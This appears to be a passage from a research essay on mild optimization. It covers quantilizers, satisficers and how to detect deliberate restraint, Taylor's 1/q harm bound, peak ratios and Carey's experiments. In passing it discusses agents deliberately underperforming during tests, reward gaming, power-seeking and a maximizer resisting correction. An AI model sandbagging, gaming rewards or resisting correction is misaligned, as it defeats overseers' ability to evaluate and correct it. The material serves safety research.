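Real quantilizers are only approximate, so this refutation is too strict. If we assume instead that the quantilizer picks uniformly at random 1 percent of the time, the average gain per choice falls only to 0.30 nats. A pick of the 120th best action then favors softmax by about 180 to 1, which is strong evidence but doesn't rule out a quantilizer that slipped.

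The erratic maximizer is easier to rule out. It gives each action other than the best a probability of about 0.0001, so a single choice of any other action in the top 100 favors the quantilizer by about 100 to 1. The weak searcher is about as hard to rule out as the softmax chooser, because the quantilizer model's log-likelihood advantage over it is 0.29 nats per choice.

The test is much worse at identifying which kind of weakness an agent has. In this example, the weak searcher, which looks at too few options, behaves nearly the same as the softmax agent, which misjudges all of them. Their policies differ by only 0.0013 nats per choice, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 3,400 choices.

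### Inferring how far the agent searched

We can also assume that the agent is a weak searcher and estimate how many options it examined. If an agent draws N options at random and keeps the best, its choice beats some fraction u of all actions, and u is usually close to 1 when N is large. The probability density of u is N × u<sup>N−1</sup>, which for a given u is highest at N = −1/ln(u). The 50th best of 1,000 actions has a u of about 0.95, so the estimate is 19 or 20 options.

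One choice gives only a very rough estimate of N, the number of actions an agent samples before taking the best one. Any N from 5 to 52 makes that choice at least half as likely as the best-fitting N does. With many choices the estimate becomes precise, but N may not describe how the agent chose. A long record from the 0.1-quantilizer gives N ≈ 19, although a quantilizer that samples until it finds an acceptable action makes only ten draws on average. The mismatch arises because the method models the quantilizer's restraint as a short search for the best action.

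Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) developed a more general version in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They assume that an agent plans with an algorithm that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far. The agent's budget is the number of steps the algorithm runs before stopping. One run to the largest budget also produces the predictions for every smaller budget, so finding the budgets that best fit an agent's behavior takes little computation.

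The first test of the budget model used simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead before each move. The budget model predicted 44 percent of their next moves, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model with a fitted β, and it recovered the five planning depths almost perfectly. The fitted β did not differ significantly between the agents. The simulated agents searched the way the budget model assumes, so the experiment shows how well the method works when that assumption holds. On records of people playing chess and a color-naming game, the budget model matched or beat softmax, and the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill.

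The budget model has an advantage because the difficulty of the search varied. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. A softmax model can't explain the switch because it depends only on how much each star is worth. Making the search harder increases a weak agent's shortfall but leaves a quantilizer's unchanged, so an evaluator can vary the difficulty to tell them apart.

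### Changing the conditions

The table shows the mean utility of four agents from the running example after their circumstances change. The satisficer chooses uniformly among actions worth at least 0.901, and the softmax chooser keeps its β of 20 throughout. When every utility doubles, the results are halved for comparison with the others.

| Change | Quantilizer | Satisficer | Weak searcher | Softmax chooser |
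|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9505 | 0.9505 | 0.9505 | 0.9505 |
| Ten times as many draws | 0.9505 | 0.9505 | 0.9952 | 0.9505 |
| Every utility doubles | 0.9505 | 0.7255 | 0.9505 | 0.9755 |
| 100 better actions appear | 1.0455 | 1.0005 | 1.0455 | 1.0505 |
| Designer asks for the top 1 percent | 0.9955 | 0.9955 | 0.9505 | 0.9505 |

Giving the agents more time distinguishes the weak searcher, which finds better actions, from the two mild agents, which don't use the extra time. Raising the stakes identifies the softmax chooser, because its mistakes become rarer as the losses from them grow. It also identifies the satisficer, because 550 actions now meet its fixed threshold.

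Adding better actions improves the quantilizer and the weak searcher by the same amount, because both depend on how an action ranks among the alternatives, so it doesn't distinguish them. The satisficer improves less because its threshold is fixed.

The last row reverses the pattern. When the designer changes the quantilizer's q to 0.01 and the satisficer's threshold to 0.991, both immediately do better, which shows that they were already capable of more. The weak searcher can't improve in this way, because only 17 percent of its searches find an action that good.

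These tests are better at ruling out restraint than at confirming it. If an agent's results improve with more time, time was limiting it, but if they don't, something else may be. The agent with coarse estimates, for example, gains nothing from extra draws and needs more accurate measurements. An evaluator therefore has to relax every limit that might matter before concluding that the agent is stopping by choice. Even then, an agent that deliberately underperforms during tests could leave the extra resources unused.

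*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives experiments of this kind a formal basis. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

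Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

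The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change before it settles on a policy, or even a perfect cheese-seeker will go the wrong way. For the same reason, a trained AI system whose parameters are frozen is generally not an agent under this definition, while the training process that produced it is. An evaluator testing for mildness therefore has to decide whether to give the finished system more time or to retrain it under new conditions. Carey's quantilizers, networks trained to copy the best human runs, would respond to a new goal only through retraining.

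The definition distinguishes agents from systems that behave like them by chance, so it does not separate the quantilizer from the weak searcher, which are both agents. Both would stop preferring price manipulation if it stopped being profitable, whereas a lookup table that happened to contain the same probabilities would not change.

Kenton and colleagues prove their method correct on the assumption that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation, so the proof doesn't cover satisficers. Suppose the mouse keeps going right as long as that gives it at least a 40 percent chance of getting the cheese. When the cheese is on the right with probability 0.4, going right succeeds 45 percent of the time and going left 55 percent. A maximizer would go left, but this mouse keeps going right until the probability falls below 0.3. An experimenter who tried only small changes would conclude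 that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is.

The mouse's failure to respond between 0.3 and 0.5 is also useful evidence. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might ignore small changes too, but it would start to respond if the cheese smelled stronger. The satisficing mouse would ignore the same changes however clearly it perceived them.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires someone to label which variables in the model describe the mechanisms of the world, such as the slipperiness of the ice. These labels can determine whether a situation counts as containing an agent. The method also gives only a yes or no answer, and they consider it theoretical. They concede that it handles changed conditions better than MEG does.

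Changing a task in ways that shouldn't affect its difficulty can help to identify confusion. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed the grids that their language model had to cross, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the route longer or adds obstacles. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures, although the model's moves became less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. An agent confused by the layout would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids. This model seems to understand the task but have difficulty with long routes.

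### Watching the search

An evaluator who can see how the agents search, as well as what they choose, needs only a few search logs to tell a satisficer from the weak searcher. A satisficer that samples until it finds an acceptable action stops after ten draws on average, but it may stop after one or after thirty, and it always takes the last action it drew. The weak searcher always makes 19 draws and chooses the last one only one time in 19.

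In the economics paper *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011), students chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. With no time limit, they missed the best option 38 percent of the time and fell short of the maximum amount by 17 percent on average.

In a second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time and were paid for whichever option was selected at a random, undisclosed moment. This gave them a reason to always select the best option they had found so far. Most switched from lower to higher amounts, as people do if they work out one sum at a time. Those who found a large amount early stopped early, and those who switched most took the longest. This fits a threshold for value but not a fixed time budget.

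The table gives the threshold, in dollars, that Caplin and colleagues estimated for each type of list. The amounts followed a roughly exponential distribution with a mean of $4, so we can calculate the expected gain from evaluating one more sum at the threshold. An optimal searcher stops when this gain equals the cost of the effort, so the gain, shown in parentheses, is the implied cost per sum.

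| Options in the list | Sums with 3 operations | Sums with 7 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 (36 cents) | 6.36 (81 cents) |
| 20 | 11.18 (24 cents) | 9.95 (33 cents) |
| 40 | 15.54 (8 cents) | 10.84 (26 cents) |

The thresholds fell when the sums were harder, so the students settled for less because searching took effort. A designed satisficer would keep the same threshold however hard the sums were. The thresholds also rose with the length of the list. The optimal rule doesn't predict this, since each sum takes the same effort in a long list as in a short one. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed. A two-minute limit raised the failure rate from 33.7 to 39.5 percent, further evidence that time was limiting them.

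They also tested whether the students were confused, using a model in which students evaluate every option but misread its value by a random amount. The errors had to be very large to fit the choices. In the lists of 40 simple sums, a typical error was about $3.50, nearly as much as the average sum was worth. Even with errors that large, the model predicted that students would miss the best option in those lists 25 percent of the time, but they missed it 38 percent of the time. It also predicted far more switches from better options to worse ones than the students made. The final choices alone were consistent with both explanations, but the intermediate selections were strong evidence against confusion.

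### Measuring ability separately

Researchers can also measure ability directly. The score from Everitt and colleagues, described in the last section, compares an agent's result with the best result it could get by fully using its abilities. They applied it to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent.

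They designed four tasks that combine several skills:

- *Information gathering.* The model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks, so it has to find out which blocks are tallest.
- *Cognitive effort.* It receives the heights and divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- *Plan and execute.* It also has to build the two towers, while 20 percent of its actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the replies it receives include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
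- *Combined.* It does all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

For the information-gathering task, the researchers measured each model's errors in a separate test where it only had to report a block's height. They added these errors to the blocks' true heights and calculated which tower a model with errors of that size would build. They ran 10,000 of these simulations for each setting, using a random pair of blocks as the zero point. Each model attempted every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

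Suppose a random pair makes a tower of 16 centimeters on average, and a model that should reach 17.8 given its measured skill reaches 17. Its score is (17 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.56. A model that was worse at measuring and could reach only 17 would score 1 for the same tower.

No model clearly used its abilities fully on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimeters, which is taller than any block could be.

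To check whether long conversations were making the models worse, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the parts one by one in a single conversation of similar length. The results were generally better than on the full task. The models also ranked roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of each model. The score also predicted fairly well how persistently a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down.

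The method assumes that the models can combine the parts. Judging by the logs, they nearly always could, but the researchers had to prompt them to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also needs tasks that divide neatly into parts. A model might try harder on the full task than on the separate tests, which could push its score above 1.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that this approach could in principle separate lacking a goal from lacking the means to pursue it. In one of their examples, a stone replaces the mouse in the maze. The stone can only do what it does, so its behavior looks optimal, but its actual, best possible and random results are all equal in the formula. The score is therefore zero divided by zero, which can't show whether the stone has the goal of getting cheese.

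In their later experiments, Arghal and colleagues looked for ability inside the model. They trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid. The probes found a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. An evaluator can use this map as another way to classify mistakes. If a bad move would have been good on the model's own map, the model was probably confused about where things were. If the move was bad even on that map, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in poor planning, a second goal or deliberate restraint. The probes recover the map only approximately, so they can't classify every move.

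### Would a satisficer look unmotivated?

Everitt and colleagues describe a low score as an unwillingness to use one's abilities. A deliberate satisficer fits this description. If it can find the best of the 1,000 actions but accepts any worth at least 0.501, its mean utility is 0.7505 and it scores 0.50, so on this score alone it looks like a half-hearted maximizer.

The low scores in the experiment may have similar causes. The prompts asked for the tallest tower, so a model that settled for a reasonably tall one would lose points. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, background goals that compete with precision. They compare this to animals that save energy.

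Encouraging a model does not reliably show whether it is mild, weak or confused. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But the encouraged model still fell well short of what its separate skills allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such messages on five models and found the same asymmetry. Messages that described the task as futile or meaningless reduced effort and quality in every model, while encouraging messages had mixed effects. A model's effort therefore depends partly on how the task is introduced, so a low score may reflect the wording rather than the model's design.

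One could also ask the model how motivated it is. Nahum and colleagues had models rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when repeated, and in a separate test the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. But the ratings correlated only 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, so they account for roughly 11 to 17 percent of the variation in quality. This correlation is too weak to show why a particular agent stopped early.

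A better approach is to score the agent on a second goal, which is to do well enough. The table shows these scores for the four agents at the start of this section, with the threshold for "well enough" set at 0.901. The scores are based on the assumption that each agent could have found the best action every time.

| Agent | Score for "as good as possible" | Score for "good enough" |
|---|---|---|
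| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Weak searcher | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Softmax chooser | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Erratic maximizer | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The quantilizer never misses the lower target, so its shortfall on the first goal looks deliberate. The uniform satisficer has the same policy and the same two scores. The other agents fall short on both goals. If separate tests showed that the weak searcher can examine only 19 options, both its scores would rise to 1.00, and the evaluator would correctly attribute its results to limited ability.

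The evaluator must choose the threshold before seeing the agent's choices. If the evaluator instead sets it at the worst of 15 observed choices, even the softmax chooser looks like a perfect satisficer. With the threshold fixed in advance at 0.901, the softmax chooser has only an 11 percent chance of passing 15 new trials in a row, and about a 1 percent chance of passing 30.

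## What the safety guarantee depends on

The tests above can show that an agent is holding back on purpose, but they can't show how much harm it will do anyway, which is what a designer of mild optimizers mostly cares about. Taylor proved a mathematical guarantee about harm in the paper that introduced quantilizers. The guarantee depends on the peak ratio, not on MEG or the outcome score, and two agents with the same MEG can have very different peak ratios.

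### A limit on hidden costs

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the written goal leaves out. The designer doesn't need to know c. The proof assumes only that c(a) is never negative, and that a q-quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

expected cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (P(a) / q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

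In the trading example, suppose manipulating the price does $500,000 of damage to other people and the other three actions do none. Human traders manipulate the price 1 percent of the time, so their expected damage is $5,000. The 0.2-quantilizer does so 5 percent of the time, so its expected damage is $25,000, exactly the limit. The maximizer's expected damage is $500,000.

The proof doesn't involve the utility function, so a 0.1-quantilizer with the goal of crashing the stock market is still at most ten times as likely to crash it as the people whose actions it samples. This limit applies to a single choice, and the ratios can multiply over a series of choices.

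Taylor also proved that no other policy with this protection gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. The protection requires a policy's expected cost to stay within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible cost function. For any action a, one such function assigns a cost of 1 to a and 0 to every other action, so the policy can't take a with probability greater than P(a)/q, where P(a) is the probability of a under the base distribution. The best policy under these ceilings takes the best action as often as its ceiling allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer works. With q = 0.2, the trading agent's ceilings are 5 percent for manipulation and 95 percent for buying a single stock, so it never does anything else.

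A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem a more important part of Taylor's work than the general idea of keeping an agent close to a safe policy. Developers of language models already do that when they penalize KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. The theorem shows that quantilizing is the right way to do it when all the designer knows about the cost is that its expected value under the base policy is small.

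*Infrafunctions and robust optimization* also explains why the agent should randomize. An agent with a single utility function can't do better by randomizing than by taking its best action. The paper replaces that function with a set of them and has the agent maximize its expected utility under whichever function in the set is worst for it. Any single action might score badly under one of these functions, so the agent can do better by randomizing over many actions. A quantilizer is the special case in which the set contains every utility function that stays close to the written one on average over the base distribution.

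### The peak ratio sets the worst case

Carey generalizes the result to policies other than quantilizers. The designer's true objective is the sum of the written reward and a hidden reward that the agent never sees. The hidden reward averages at least −k, for a known k, over human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. If the hidden reward is never positive, a policy with a peak ratio of t has an average hidden reward of −t × k in the worst case.

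The policy's expected cost can't exceed t × k, by the same calculation as for the quantilizer. It can reach t × k if the entire cost falls on the action with the largest ratio, t. If that action has base probability P, its cost can be k/P while the average cost over the base distribution is only k. The policy takes that action with probability t × P, so its expected cost is t × k.

In the thousand-action example, an agent's peak ratio is its probability of choosing the top action divided by 0.001. The fourth column of the table gives the chance of disaster if the top action is catastrophic and the others are harmless. The last column gives each agent's guaranteed performance (mean utility minus worst-case hidden cost) for k = 0.005. The weak searcher, softmax chooser and erratic maximizer were built to match the quantilizer's mean utility.

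| Agent | Mean utility | Peak ratio | Chance of disaster | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.5005 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.9505 | 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| Weak searcher, best of 19 | 0.9505 | 18.8 | 1.9% | 0.86 |
| Softmax chooser, β = 20 | 0.9505 | 19.8 | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| Erratic maximizer, ε = 0.099 | 0.9505 | 901 | 90% | −3.55 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 100% | −4.00 |

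The four agents with a mean utility of 0.9505 have the same known-utility MEG, but the erratic maximizer is 90 times as likely as the quantilizer to cause the disaster. KL divergence wrongly rated the quantilizer as less mild than the weak searcher and the softmax chooser, which are both about twice as likely as the quantilizer to take the top action. The peak ratio is the largest of the ratios, whereas KL divergence averages their logarithms, so a high ratio on one action barely affects KL divergence if the agent rarely takes that action.

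### A safer score with a worse agent

The average outcome score ranks these agents correctly, but it is easy to construct a case where it ranks agents incorrectly.

Suppose an agent takes the top action 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 1,000. Its average outcome score is 3.14 bits, its MEG is 0.09 and its KL divergence from a uniform choice is 1.28. All three are lower than the quantilizer's, but the agent takes the top action 20 times as often. It looks mild on these measures because its many random choices lower the averages.

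The outcome score puts a weak limit on how often an agent takes the top action. No choice scores below zero, so an agent that takes the top action with probability p averages at least 9.97 × p bits. The quantilizer averages 4.72 bits, so its p is at most about 47 percent. This limit tightens slowly as disasters become rarer. If the plan that scores best on the written goal is a disaster with a default probability of one in a billion, an agent that averages 4.72 bits could still choose it up to 16 percent of the time. A peak ratio of 10 would limit that probability to one in 100 million.

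Even this weak limit doesn't hold if the dangerous action isn't near the top of the ranking. An agent that always takes the 500th best action scores 1 bit, which is lower than the random chooser's score, but its peak ratio is the same as the maximizer's. If the 500th best action is the catastrophic one, the agent takes it every time.

The peak ratio is much harder to measure than an average. If an action never appears in n trials, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. Confirming that a one-in-a-billion disaster has become no more than ten times as likely would take around 300 million trials in which the disaster never occurs. Evidence for a low peak ratio therefore has to come mainly from how the agent works, for example from inspecting a program that draws actions from the base distribution and accepts one draw in ten.

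### When the base distribution is unsafe

The guarantee limits the agent's risk relative to its base distribution, so it is less reassuring when the base distribution is less safe. If the base distribution is human decisions, and people cause a certain kind of disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause it as often as once in 100.

It is hard to find out whether a base distribution is safe enough. In the comments on *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, one critic argues that the post's assumed bound hides most of the difficulty. To estimate the average cost of a supposedly safe agent, someone would have to run it many times and would inevitably encounter its most dangerous behavior. Another commenter had in mind a record of what people do in some limited setting. Such a record already exists and may be enough for ordinary harms, but it can't show the rate of a disaster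 that hasn't happened yet.

Marklund and colleagues give some support for treating a uniform distribution as a neutral choice. They study "uninformed policies", which contain no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, and would need training to accomplish anything else, good or bad. However, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules expected to favor power for most goals.

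The two papers are compatible because they spread probability over different things. Marklund and colleagues' robot chooses joint movements at random, and nearly all random movements achieve nothing. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers*, the options are outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such outcomes require the agent to gain control of some resource first. If we average over every way of assigning utilities to outcomes, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution chooses one of those 900 outcomes 90% of the time, at any value of q.

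If the base distribution consists of random movements, even the best tenth of them would accomplish little. A useful agent would therefore need an extremely small q, which would make the 1/q limit too large to be reassuring.

### When good surprises are possible

The proof also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so no action is better than its score under the written goal. Carey's extension allows hidden rewards of up to c. The worst-case loss for a policy with a peak ratio of t then rises from t × k to t × k + (t − 1) × c.

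The loss grows because one demonstrated action can be much worse than the written goal suggests without changing the average, if most of the others are slightly better. In the thousand-action example with k = 0.005, a ceiling of only 0.05 lowers the quantilizer's guaranteed performance from 0.90 to 0.45. An imitator, which copies the base distribution, has a peak ratio of 1, so its guarantee stays at 0.50.

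Without a ceiling, any policy that differs from the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose half of all ordinary research projects have large hidden benefits and half have equally large hidden harms. People who choose projects without knowing which are which do no net harm on average. But if the written goal happens to favor the harmful projects, a quantilizer chooses only those. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper similarly found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

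Carey also considers the reverse case, where hidden gains have no limit but hidden losses can't exceed some amount L. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing or imitating, never from quantilizing. In the example, if all the top actions carry the full loss, the 0.1-quantilizer is left with 0.9505 − L, less than the maximizer's 1 − L. The imitator is guaranteed 0.4955 however large L is, so the maximizer has the better guarantee only if L is below about 0.50.

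The case for quantilizing depends on the assumption that an action can be far worse than it looks but not far better. This is plausible for a limited task such as building a tower or playing a game, where the designer can describe success fairly completely and mostly worries about side effects. It is less plausible for tasks with wide-ranging consequences.

### When q is too small

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of optimization that selects a rare exploit. A text generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent a spurious score that the rare output triggers, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but a maximizer always produces the rare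 one, which has the highest reward and the lowest true acceptability.

We can calculate what a quantilizer would do here.

| q | Chance of the rare output | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate quantilizing is a clear improvement on imitation, but quantilizing below q ≈ 0.064 is worse than imitation. Someone watching the reward wouldn't notice the change, since the reward rises only from 0.62 to 0.64 while the true acceptability falls by more than half. The limit of 1/q holds in every row, but at q = 0.02 it allows the rare output to become 50 times as likely, which is enough to make that output certain.

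### Safer than a maximizer, not safer than imitation

The guarantee allows a quantilizer to do up to 1/q times as much expected harm as the base distribution, which is more whenever q is below 1. This supports Jermyn's concern in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that extra power brings extra danger, but a reply to the post argued that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than imitation.

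In the table of guarantees, the quantilizer's worst-case cost is 0.05, ten times the imitator's 0.005. But it gains 0.45 in mean utility, so its guaranteed performance is higher. Quantilizing makes sense when the extra utility is worth the extra risk. The imitator is the better choice for a designer who only wants to avoid harm.

MIRI mentions a variant that Taylor calls targeted-impact quantilization, which is meant to get more benefit without a proportional rise in cost. The designer picks a restricted domain and requires the agent to have a low impact only there. Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from, because the final condition in Taylor's paper seems to produce the same algorithm as before.

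A maximizer would be acceptable if the goal's errors were small everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes between an error that is small on tested cases and one with a known limit across every policy the agent could choose. If the written goal misjudges no policy by more than ε, the maximizer loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy, because its own policy might be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. Knowing only the average error over ordinary actions gives a much weaker guarantee. An average error of 0.005 over 1,000 actions could come from a single error of 5. Designers can test for a small average error but rarely for small errors everywhere, and quantilizers are meant for designers who know only the average.

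Researchers disagree about whether the lost performance is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects limited optimization to lose too much, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part. In the thousand-action example, the loss is only 5 percent of the maximum utility because the utilities are evenly spaced. If the kth best action were worth 1/k, the 0.1-quantilizer would average 0.05 and lose 95 percent. Quantilizing loses little on tasks where many ordinary actions are nearly as good as the best one, and much more on tasks where success requires a rare insight.

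Cross and colleagues (2026) still list quantilizers as a possible way forward, but for a different reason. They suggest that such systems could be easier to redirect if someone finds a flaw in the goal, whereas a maximizer might try to prevent the correction. The guarantee supports this if resisting correction is very rare in the base distribution, because a quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does.

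### What Carey's experiments found

Carey compared quantilizers with an imitator and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the flawed reward, on each of the three simulated tasks described earlier: the car between two hills (Mountain Car), the hopping robot (Hopper) and Video Pinball. The quantilizers' q ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, and Carey trained five copies of each from different random starting points.

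| Task | Demonstrations | Top 1 percent | Can the hidden reward be positive? | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | Yes, without limit | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | Yes, without limit | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | No | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents, which gamed the reward, in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at one value of q. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore clearly holds across the tasks only for reinforcement learning.

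The guarantee applies to only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is a penalty for trapping the ball between the bumpers and so is never positive. Contrary to what the theory predicted, quantilizing worked best in Hopper. The written reward there was the average forward lean, and the human demonstrations that leaned further forward also tended to score better on the true objective, so the 0.01-quantilizer learned from better players. It succeeded because the written reward was a good guide over the range of human behavior, and such a reward would have been worth exploiting with or without a worst-case guarantee.

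The pinball result is a weak test of the theory because the quantilizers were not reliably quantilizing. In the other two tasks, a smaller q led to a higher written reward, as it should. Pinball showed no clear trend, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the games they were copying. The best 1 percent of 380 games is about four games, which is very little data for a network that has to learn to play from images.

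The Hopper agent also departed from the definition. At each moment its networks predicted how likely a person was to push each joint forward, push it back or leave it alone, and the agent made the average movement. Averaging removes the random draw and can produce movements that no demonstrator made. Carey proves that a policy can do arbitrarily badly if it puts any probability on actions outside the base distribution, so the agent that did best in the experiments had no guarantee.

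### Choosing q from the quality of the goal

A designer who trusts the guarantee still has to choose q. In the thousand-action example, the quantilizer's guaranteed performance is about 1 − q/2 − k/q, where q/2 is the utility it loses by accepting worse actions and k/q is the worst-case hidden cost. Guaranteed performance is highest when these two losses are equal, at q = √(2k). A hidden cost of k = 0.005 gives q = 0.1, the value used throughout. If k is 100 times smaller, the best q is 0.01, and once k reaches 0.5, the best quantilizer is the imitator.

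This calculation requires a number for k, and the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen objects in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) that we know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. The post proposes measuring how reliable the goal is and working out the permitted amount of optimization from that:

1. The agent learns a probability distribution over how good each policy might truly be, for example from people's ratings of completed tasks.
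2. The designer checks these estimates on ordinary policies that weren't used in training, and calculates a limit on the average error. The error is large when the estimates gave a low probability to the true value.
3. For any other policy distribution, the limit grows in proportion to its peak ratio. The proof is the same as for the cost bound, with the error in place of the cost.
4. The agent considers every utility function that is consistent with the limit and chooses the distribution that does best under the worst one.

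As estimates improve, the limit tightens and the agent optimizes harder. But such limits can be very loose. Gillen cites one guaranteeing that a program that recognizes handwritten digits has an error rate of at most about 16 percent, when the true rate is about 1.8 percent. An agent that relied on a limit this loose would be much more cautious than it needed to be.

One commenter pointed out that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. A penalty on KL divergence, for instance, protects against a different set of errors than a quantilizer does. Gillen agreed that the question is which set best matches the errors in real goals. Another commenter worried that developers will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly more, since each step adds little risk and they can see the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen replied that deriving q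 from a measurement might make it a little less tempting to change than a number picked by hand, but conceded that the method limits capabilities in a way people will want to bypass.

### Cutting off the top

If the best-scoring actions are the most suspicious, the agent could avoid them altogether. It might sample actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the base distribution, or always take the action at the 99th.

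In the thousand-action example, an agent that skips the top 10 actions draws from the next 90, each with probability 1/90. If all the disasters are among the top 10, its chance of causing one is zero, compared with 10 percent for the 0.1-quantilizer. But its mean utility falls to 0.9455 and its peak ratio rises to 11.1, so its guaranteed performance at k = 0.005 is 0.89, slightly below the quantilizer's 0.90. Skipping the top 10 concentrates the probability on fewer actions, and the hidden cost might be on one of those. An agent that always takes the 10th best action has a peak ratio of 1,000 and a guarantee of −4.01, slightly worse than the maximizer's.

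A designer should therefore exclude the highest-scoring policies only with some evidence that they are dangerous, which Gillen's method can provide. If the designer knows only a limit on how far the written utility is, on average, from the true one, the best policy is always a quantilizer. When the agent also estimates its own uncertainty about each policy, the best distribution sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring policies because the estimates for them are too noisy.

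Gillen and collaborators took this further in *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023). They argue that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors in its goal should simply maximize expected true value, because it already discounts implausibly high scores. In one of their examples, the size of the error varies widely between actions. A very high score then mostly indicates a large error, and the expected true value of the highest-scoring actions falls back toward the average. The best action has a moderate score, and the agent can choose it without randomizing.

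The distribution of the errors determines whether this happens. When the team varied the distributions of true values and errors, the highest scores became untrustworthy only if large errors were more common than equally large true values and the error distribution's tail was at least as heavy as an exponential's. In another example, the errors came from three sources with different averages, and the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased. An agent that avoided only the highest scores would still have chosen some bad actions with middling scores.

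All of this requires correct beliefs, which the team doubts a real agent could have. In a simulation where some actions were safe and others had unreliable scores, an agent that used estimated beliefs instead of true ones had the original problem again, because it was maximizing a flawed estimate of a flawed goal. The team therefore returned to mild optimizers as a fallback for agents whose beliefs about their own errors are wrong, though the report includes no test of them in that role.

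## Repeated choices, successors and helpers

The 1/q guarantee covers a single choice, but a working agent makes thousands. It may also build or hire other agents, which can choose by a different rule. A score based on one decision can miss both problems.

### Ten choices in a row

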